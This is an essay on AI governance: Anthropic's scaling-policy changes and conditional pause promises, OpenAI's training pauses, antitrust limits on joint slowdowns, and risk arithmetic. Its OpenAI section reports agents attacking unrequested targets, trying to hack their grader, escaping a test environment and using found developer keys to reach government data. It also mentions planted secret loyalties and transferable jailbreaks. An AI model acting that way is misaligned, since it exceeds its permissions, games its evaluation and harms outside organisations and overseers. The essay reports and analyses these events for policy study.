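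Experiments can detect effects on users that raters might not notice from reading a transcript. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 people answered questions about their values before and after conversations, and talking with language models temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal concerns. A temporary shift may not matter much, but the result shows that people's values can change in conversation. A lab could run similar experiments with its own users.

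Reliance is least suitable as a stand-in for disempowerment in the economy and the state. A lab could reduce all three distortion rates to zero while selling the agents that replaced Ines's colleagues. More accurate and less flattering models might speed up the replacement, because employers would trust them with more work. Measuring reliance can also overstate disempowerment, since someone may consult a model about every decision and still have a job that their employer cannot fill with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Conversation data are therefore useful for studying AI's influence on beliefs and culture, but they provide very little evidence about whether institutions still need people.

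### What economic data add

Labs also have data on how people use AI at work, which is more relevant to Ines's problem. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts Claude's use by task and by how much of the work people hand over. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that just over half of Claude.ai conversations involved "augmentation", in which people learn, refine work or get feedback. Where companies had connected Claude directly to their own software, most use was automated.

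In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, which is built for longer tasks. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. About two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people handing over the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code, and the rest came from differences in what they were making.

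Some of the evidence is more reassuring. In work associated with better-paid occupations, Claude produced more per turn, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns as in the lowest-paid group. People were still closely involved in the more valuable work, at least in the chat products Anthropic studied.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, since they might be learning to do more valuable work. But they were predicting their own future, and their optimism is a poor measure of their bargaining power, just as a thumbs up is a poor measure of whether advice is good.

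The data provide a little evidence about how much employers still need workers. They can show which tasks people hand over and how completely, but not whether a firm then hires fewer people or pays them less. About 30 percent of the survey's respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and a clerk who lost her job to an automated system and never used Claude would not appear in the survey. One lab's usage data also cannot show how much a political party still needs volunteers or a state still needs taxes on wages. National statistics on employment, pay and tax revenue would be better evidence.

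### Changing the market instead

If the problem is that people have less to bargain with, better conversations are unlikely to solve it. Some writers would instead change the market for AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes that labs be required by law, or expected by convention, to let other organisations fine-tune their models (train them further to change how they behave) and align them differently.

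A trade union, for example, could hire a specialist firm to turn a leading lab's model into an adviser that puts the interests of payroll clerks first. The firm would need much deeper access than an ordinary customer has, including the ability to retrain all the model's weights. Outside inspectors would check that the lab provided this access properly. Alternatively, the lab would give its weights to secure third parties, who would run the service. The lab would sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that gave it much control over the result.

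Greenblatt compares this to telephone and utility companies that must separate parts of their business so that others can compete. The aim is to spread power as open models do, without publishing weights that anyone could misuse. Labs might earn about as much as before, while other companies competed to align models with their users. Another layer of protection would block help with biological weapons and similar dangers.

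The proposal is a sketch that took Greenblatt about an hour and a half. One commenter argued that closed AI concentrates power because labs make large profits and keep better models for themselves, and that access to fine-tuning fixes neither problem. Another replied that fine-tuning access could reduce the labs' profits if the firms doing the fine-tuning took a share. Greenblatt separately suggests that labs release models more often, which would narrow the gap between internal and public models.

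It could also undo some of the other safeguards labs have adopted. A firm able to retrain a model could remove its training against helping with power grabs, or add a secret loyalty of its own. The protective layer would have to guard against both, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a power grab. A single lab could open its models this way without waiting for a law, and outside firms could easily check whether the access worked. But users of other labs' models would gain nothing unless those labs did the same.

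Greenblatt would like everyone to have an AI representative that advises and acts for them. A commenter objected that governments and large companies would have better AI and more skilled staff to use it, so they would win any contest until AI was good enough to make human skill irrelevant. By then, people would have little left to bargain with. Another commenter thought this treated the powerful as a single group, when they compete with one another and often need allies.

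The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, favours spreading decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful. Greenblatt ranks this lower because businesses already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI, and this work may also speed up the development of AI that replaces those people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) instead proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that models process, and urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The revenue could support people like Ines, but it would not restore their bargaining power.

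All of these measures would work better if they came early. An AI representative could do little for Ines after her employer had automated the payroll. A year earlier, when the company still needed all eleven clerks, the representative could have warned them about the automation and helped them negotiate together.

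## Promises to pause development, and why Anthropic made them conditional

Taxes on AI, wider access to models and AI representatives for people like Ines would all take time to set up, and labs could provide some of that time by developing AI more slowly. But labs are racing, and one that slows down alone may fall behind. In September 2023 Anthropic nevertheless promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to delay a dangerous model until it had suitable safeguards, and this promise did not seem to depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

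### The promise of 2023

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft before going further. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and defined only the nearer levels in detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

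Anthropic hoped that the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other labs would copy it. Both happened to some extent. To meet its ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require such frameworks.

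The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The uncertain evidence was enough for Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it was a weak basis for asking competitors or governments to act.

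The promise also had an exception from the start. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. GovAI concludes that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise to pause was binding and did not correct it.

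### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other labs from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved some harder measures to the second, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. It also removed the language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable.

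GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did not match it, but now it starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would produce similar behaviour if everyone knew exactly what every lab was doing. Without that knowledge, the new rule favours going ahead in cases where the old one favoured delay.

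Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful labs would set the pace of development, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It also said that no single lab could put in place some of the safeguards it might need later. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that defending a model against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

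The argument depends on what the world loses when Anthropic falls behind. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still exert this influence, though less strongly.

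That last concession weakens the case against pausing. If Anthropic could still influence other labs from second place, a pause would do less harm than the collective-action argument suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) also objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a lab that leads in order to set an example draws its competitors into a faster race. The recruitment story is plausible evidence that labs copy one another's easier practices, but little evidence that they would copy a burdensome one, such as a long delay.

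By June, Anthropic had said explicitly that it would support a joint pause if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The company also warned that slowing down alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

### Three commitments that depend on competitors

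In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on what other developers do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automated research.

| Name of the commitment | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
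| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

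Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and finds that a hostile state could probably steal it. Improving the security will take five months.

If Anthropic is a year ahead of everyone, the first commitment requires it to wait. If it learns in the third month of waiting that a competitor is eight weeks from a similar model, it no longer has a significant lead, so the first commitment stops applying. The second then applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that this competitor can show it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic must delay until its own protection is as good. Without that evidence, Anthropic may resume with its security work unfinished. The third might require Anthropic to copy a good safeguard from a lab that is behind, but not to stop work while doing so.

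Now suppose two other labs have equally capable models and both can show that their models are safe from state hackers. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, but the second requires it to delay until its protection matches theirs. It would probably wait the full five months. The third commitment could also apply to any security tool that Anthropic could afford to copy.

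In the last case, one of the two competitors is careful and the other has hardly any protection. The second commitment depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless lab cancels it. Anthropic must still try to match the careful lab's best affordable safeguards, but it has not promised to delay. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the three commitments do not cover, and has said since April that it may do so.

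Anthropic therefore makes a firm promise to wait only when it has a comfortable lead or its close competitors are also careful, not when a careless competitor is close behind. This follows from the collective-action argument, since Anthropic thinks pausing while a careless lab continues would do harm. The standard of evidence is harder to defend. Labs reveal little about their internal models, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that everybody else is careful. Without such evidence, it is not bound to delay. The company accepts that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

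Labs could reduce this problem by letting outsiders inspect them. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in showing one another that they take safety seriously. It has an interest in doing so itself, because its competitors may be as unsure about Anthropic as it is about them.

### When a lab argues that others are already dangerous

If a careless competitor has similar capabilities, Anthropic might justify continuing development on the basis of marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what other labs' models already pose. Under the old policy, the main test was whether a model's risk was acceptable in itself.

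Suppose four labs each create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, for a total of about 4 percent. Each lab can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, the total would fall only to about 3 percent and it would lose its influence over the other three. If all four continue for this reason, the total stays at about 4 percent, even though each lab's reasoning is correct and stopping together would have removed the risk.

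Anthropic has added some checks for this situation. Normally its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and bases its decision even partly on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the report. It must also describe how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

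The approval rule makes it harder for two executives to excuse themselves quietly. But the trust elects most of the board, so the two bodies are not fully independent, and neither has to consult anyone outside the company. The extra vote is also required only if someone inside the company decides that marginal risk played a "major" role. An executive who wanted to avoid the vote could claim that the model was acceptably safe in itself and mention competitors only in passing. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, which would make such a claim more awkward if an outside reviewer disagreed.

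### Meeting the automated-research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as it ever did over an extended period without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

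Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose a lab normally triples its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, it would make two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Cotra's estimates of the labour involved suggest that this takes far more than doubling what each researcher gets done.

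In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown in research. For example, if new ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would have halved, and AI doubled the pace of research, overall progress would continue at its old rate. The company wants to detect the start of a process that keeps speeding up, and it admits that this has been difficult to define.

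The November announcement was a forecast, and its key word was "expect". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the filing bases the determination on future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document covers a single model, while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not explain in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

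Meeting the threshold did not trigger a pause. Under version 3.4, it brought into play a set of company plans:

- ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- central logging of all critical AI development, which is also a safeguard against insiders
- systematic tests of the models' alignment
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) than all the participants in the company's bug-bounty programmes
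- risk reports on this work, with review by at least one independent outsider.

Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that no user, thief, insider or misaligned model is likely to cause a catastrophe. It does not commit to following that recommendation unilaterally.

The competitor commitments probably did not require a delay either. Even if the expected models were imminent, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei wrote that month that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also did not obviously have strong evidence that every competitor was careful. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had described safety incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

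Before February 2026, a similar announcement would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, delay its work, or openly rely on the exception for careless competitors. GovAI reports that the company saw a perverse incentive in this, because a lab would rather not declare that it has met a threshold that might force an expensive pause. The November announcement fits that explanation, since Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to tell investors about anything important, so the new policy may not be why it made the announcement.

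### OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic based its November announcement on a forecast, whereas OpenAI had twice stopped training earlier in the year because of things its models had already done. The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Amodei says a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the pause covered only some training.

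The second pause came in September. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, they found developer keys and used them to reach data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

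OpenAI said in November that it had paused training from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. If those dates are right, the pause had lasted about five days before the public heard of it on 25 or 26 September.

A lab can more easily take responsibility for a pause when the danger comes from its own systems. If OpenAI's agents are attacking other companies, OpenAI can stop them by stopping the job, without any action from Google or Anthropic. A competitor that keeps training undermines the pause less, because it cannot make OpenAI's model escape. OpenAI can also tell when to resume, because it can find the hole in its network, close it, and test the repair. If a lab pauses because of a race, nobody can say when the race has become safe enough to rejoin.

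A lab also has better incentives to stop when its software breaks into other organisations. It faces angry customers, possible lawsuits and attention from regulators, so stopping may be the cheapest option as well as the responsible one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had closed its most expensive ChatGPT subscription to new customers. A pause can have more than one motive, although the shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped training when it did.

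OpenAI's pauses were still weak as promises. The company chose when to stop, what counted as an adequate repair and when to restart, and an outsider could not easily have confirmed that training had stopped. The pauses also came after the harm, and waiting for an incident before pausing works only if the first serious one is survivable. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies as the one in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. Similar though milder incidents had happened at other labs, so even a perfect repair at OpenAI would have left the same kind of hazard elsewhere.

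### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Anthropic would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that no safety incident or credible sign of one had prompted the decision.

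None of the three competitor commitments appears to have required this delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's stock-market filing as a refusal to slow down alone, except by admitting outside evaluators, and as a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless its AI could improve itself. The delay shows that a lab can make at least a small unilateral pause in the middle of a race. It came eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so the company had plenty of money but also new shareholders who might have objected.

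Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial when American labs are so close together. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But the delay may affect safety much less than it affects the company's position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

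Anthropic had also agreed to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to do AI research. This is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it applies each time a new model could speed up work on the next one. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei would like legislators to consider a rule of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

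These figures have wide ranges and depend on a model of how AI progress works, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Comparing them is more useful, and suggests that a lab could give up a lot of its commercial lead by delaying one training run and gain very little time, because its researchers and existing models would keep working. A critic could fairly answer that Anthropic's stated purpose was to secure and align one model, and that six weeks might be enough to do that better even if the delay hardly affected the rest of the field.

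### The dispute over the dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that moving away from the implied promise to pause was its biggest change. According to GovAI, he defends the change partly on the practical grounds that the ASL-3 protections had taken a great deal of effort to develop, some stricter standards were unachievable, and strong enough regulation looked unlikely.

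GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund came to a similar view after a negative first reaction. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because the second would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also doubted Anthropic would ever have paused. They welcomed the new risk reports and the published list of safety goals, although the company still sets those goals and grades its own progress.

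GovAI's remaining worries are about the effects the promise had even while untested. Breaking it would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have sent governments a costly and therefore believable signal of danger. A risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then explains why it is going ahead would neither cause a scandal nor send that signal. Other labs had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken theirs. GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what others did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

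Others think Anthropic should not have dropped the promise at all. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs in its AI Safety Index, has called on the company to restore it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection applies even if version 3.0 is the better policy. If a lab can withdraw a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have less reason to rely on its later promises, including, in Anthropic's case, the three commitments that replaced this one.

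On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the dropped commitments. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The signers are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, but their complaint about inconsistency is hard to dismiss because Anthropic has declared that its own threshold for accelerating research has been met and has continued the research.

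Lifland starts from the same collective action problem as Anthropic but reaches a different conclusion. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

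Amodei and Lifland differ most on how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that might fit within America's lead over China. Lifland expects the work to take many years, and no American lab has a lead that long. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead would expire long before the work was finished, even if the company kept it.

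### The legal obstacle to slowing down together

If a lab would lose too much by pausing alone, labs could pause together, but competition law makes that risky. A company may usually decide by itself to sell less or improve its products more slowly, but an agreement between competitors to do so can be illegal because customers lose the benefit of competition. Good intentions are not necessarily a defence.

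In September 2026 the labs came close enough to joint action to test this. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting. Amodei's first essay, published the same weekend, proposed that each lab admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic would do unilaterally, and that labs in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

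On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement. Executives can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing to one, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still racing each other. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation long before a court decides it, because a lab's lawyers may advise against the meetings and exchanges of information that a real agreement would need.

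The case also bears on Anthropic's conditional commitments. A lab that promises to delay whatever others do has plainly acted alone, but a public promise to delay if competitors are equally careful is closer to an offer, and a plaintiff could argue that a competitor who then slows down has accepted it. Making the promise conditional therefore solves part of the collective action problem but may increase the legal risk. Outside evaluators could help, since they can confirm what each lab is doing without the labs exchanging plans directly.

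Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would allow labs to hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for safety could also shelter agreements to keep prices high or newcomers out, and the companies asking for the exemption would profit from either.

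Karpf doubts that labs should set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company that is currently winning proposes it. A law would avoid both his objection and the antitrust problem, because labs that obey the same rule do not have to agree with one another. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation with mandatory testing, a waiting period before new models do AI research, and a power to block training when safety has not kept up with capability. When reporters asked President Trump in September about slowing AI, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

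## When one lab's action lowers the total risk

Without a law that binds every lab, a lab that acts cannot count on the others to do the same, so how much good it does depends heavily on the kind of risk. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Who acts | How anyone can check | If other labs do not follow | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against AI-enabled coups | The lab's board and senior staff | Logs and model audits, mostly inside the lab | Its own insiders still face the controls, but a government can go elsewhere | Plots at other labs and by heads of state |
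| Model specifications | The staff who write the rules and train the model | Anyone can test refusals, but few can see the training | Users turn to a model that refuses less | Plots made of lawful requests, and models outside the rules |
| Refusal of two military uses | The lab's chief executive | The refusal is public, but the lab cannot see how the military uses its model | The military buys from a competitor | Both uses, wherever the law allows them |
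| Governance of internal AI | The lab's safety reviewers | Outside assessors, if the lab admits them | Other labs' internal models stay hidden | The race to automate research |
| Agent protocols | Standards bodies, and each company that adopts a protocol | Published specifications and test purchases | Less careful agents may win customers | Harm that breaks no rule, such as high prices without an agreement |
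| Measuring disempowerment in chats | The lab's researchers and trainers | Outside tests of the model, though not of the private conversations | Users who want a more compliant model can find one | Lost bargaining power at work and in politics |
| Promises to pause | The lab's leaders | Outsiders can rarely confirm that training has stopped | Competitors catch up or pull ahead | Competitors' models, and the race itself |

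The column on other labs matters most for the total risk, because a customer can turn to another lab much more easily than an insider can. Simple arithmetic with made-up numbers shows roughly how much this matters.

### Three calculations

Suppose five labs each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period, and these chances are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 41 percent. If one lab removes its own risk completely, which is the most it can do with its own systems, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

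One lab's action can lower the total risk when the danger comes from that lab's own systems, such as an unreleased model that escapes its test environment or an executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model. OpenAI's pauses to repair its containment are a good example.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, since labs use similar methods and hire one another's staff. In the extreme case, the only danger is a single shared flaw that would cause all five disasters together. The total risk is then 10 percent, and it stays at 10 percent if only one lab repairs its model.

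The calculation also assumes that the other four labs behave as before. If the careful lab falls behind and less careful ones take the lead, their risks may rise. An increase from 10 to only about 12.3 percent at each of the four would bring the total back to 41 percent. Anthropic's argument against a unilateral pause relies on an effect of this kind. But nobody has measured the effect, and the careful lab's example could instead make the others safer.

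Refusing harmful requests works differently, because customers can go to other suppliers. Suppose a lab serves 40 percent of the demand for some harmful use and then refuses all of it. If 90 percent of those requests go elsewhere, 36 percent of the original demand moves and only 4 percent disappears. This assumes that the replacement models do the job equally well and that demand doesn't grow in the meantime.

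The refusal of the two military uses is the clearest example, because the Pentagon moved all its work from Claude to other models. But that was ordinary work, so the move doesn't measure demand for the uses Anthropic had refused. Refusals under a model specification are similar when a user can take the same request to a more compliant model. A lab's decision not to sell agents that replace clerks is also similar if the clerks' employer can buy equivalent agents elsewhere.

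A refusal can have a much larger effect if others have already refused. Suppose a second lab, which also served 40 percent of the original demand, now refuses too, and the remaining suppliers can take on only half of what the two labs turned away. Those suppliers already served 20 points of demand and gain 40, so the total is 60. The second refusal removes 36 points, nine times as much as the first. A lab that judged its refusal only by the immediate effect would overlook that it may make the next refusal more effective.

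If only one lab has a dangerous capability, its safeguard can remove the whole risk, provided the safeguard works perfectly, nobody steals the model, and no competitor catches up. A lab whose internal model is far ahead of everyone else's is in roughly this position, and Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead applies to a similar situation.

The leader may not keep its lead. Suppose a careless competitor reaches the same capability after four months. Over a year, the leader would run its dangerous model for 12 months and the competitor would run its own for eight. The leader's safeguard would remove all the danger for the first four months and half of it afterwards, which is 12 of the 20 months of exposure, or 60 percent. That is still far better than the refusal above, and the first four months might be enough time to warn a government or help others adopt the safeguard.

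None of these calculations covers the case of two pricing agents that keep coffee expensive without an agreement, because the harm comes from how the agents respond to each other. The calculations also leave out most of gradual disempowerment, which depends on how many institutions still need people.

### How one lab can change the others

A lab can also lower the total risk by making other labs safer. Suppose that in the five-lab calculation, the careful lab's influence cuts the risk at each of the other four from 10 to 8 percent. The total then falls from 34 to about 28 percent, nearly as large a drop as the lab achieved by removing all its own risk.

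Labs do copy one another, as they did with Anthropic's scaling policy, but writing a framework is fairly cheap. Turning down the Pentagon was expensive, and competitors took the work. Labs can also follow a bad example, as GovAI fears they will now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

Shared tools make copying easier. Anthropic and Google gave away the protocols that many companies' agents now use, and the rating instructions used to measure disempowerment in Claude's conversations are also public. A competitor can use either without giving up any revenue. Anthropic has committed to match a competitor's better safeguard where it can do so at similar or lower cost, which could help such tools spread.

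Published evidence has had a more visible effect on people outside the labs than on competing labs. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave legislators a figure to ask about. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after the two labs disclosed that agents had escaped. Publishing evidence may also intensify the race if a competitor learns that it is behind.

Agent protocols are the best example of one lab influencing others through standards, though adopters can still choose weak settings. Laws can bind labs that would never follow another lab's example voluntarily. Several governments now require the kind of safety framework that some labs had already written, so legislators can build on voluntary practice. Nothing comparable has happened with the two military uses, and there is little sign that controls on a lab's own executives are spreading by any of these routes.

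A law can cover every large lab and still miss risks that arise among them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for implying that systemic risk comes only from the most advanced models. The Act also counts a risk as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, which is a poor measure of damage to democratic debate. Bank regulators have faced a similar problem, since supervising each bank doesn't always reveal a danger to the whole banking system.

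### Safe banks and a safe banking system

In September 2000, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, told bank supervisors that they were concentrating too much on individual banks. In that speech, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) called this focus the micro-prudential view. The macro-prudential view looks at the whole financial system, much as an investor cares more about a portfolio than about any one share in it.

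In Crockett's examples, each bank acts sensibly. A bank that lends more cautiously in a recession protects itself. If every bank does so, businesses cannot borrow, more of them fail, and the quality of the banks' existing loans falls. Selling assets into a falling market can also protect one bank but harm them all if every bank sells. Supervisors who approved each decision separately would allow the crisis that the decisions cause together.

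Even a precaution that works for one bank can cause trouble when all banks take it. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines this problem in the case of diversification, or spreading loans over different kinds of borrower. In a simplified version, three banks can lend to farms, shops or builders, and each sector has an independent 10 percent chance of a disastrous year.

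If three banks each lend to a different sector, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail together is only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If every bank instead divides its loans equally among the three sectors and can survive one bad sector but not two, each bank's chance of failing drops to 2.8 percent. But the banks are now identical, so they all fail in the same years, and the chance that all three fail rises from 0.1 to 2.8 percent.

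Labs could become alike in the same way if they all copied the best available safeguard. Each would be safer, but one method of defeating the safeguard might then work on all of them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a jailbreak found at one lab that works on similar systems at other labs before any lab's internal review can respond.

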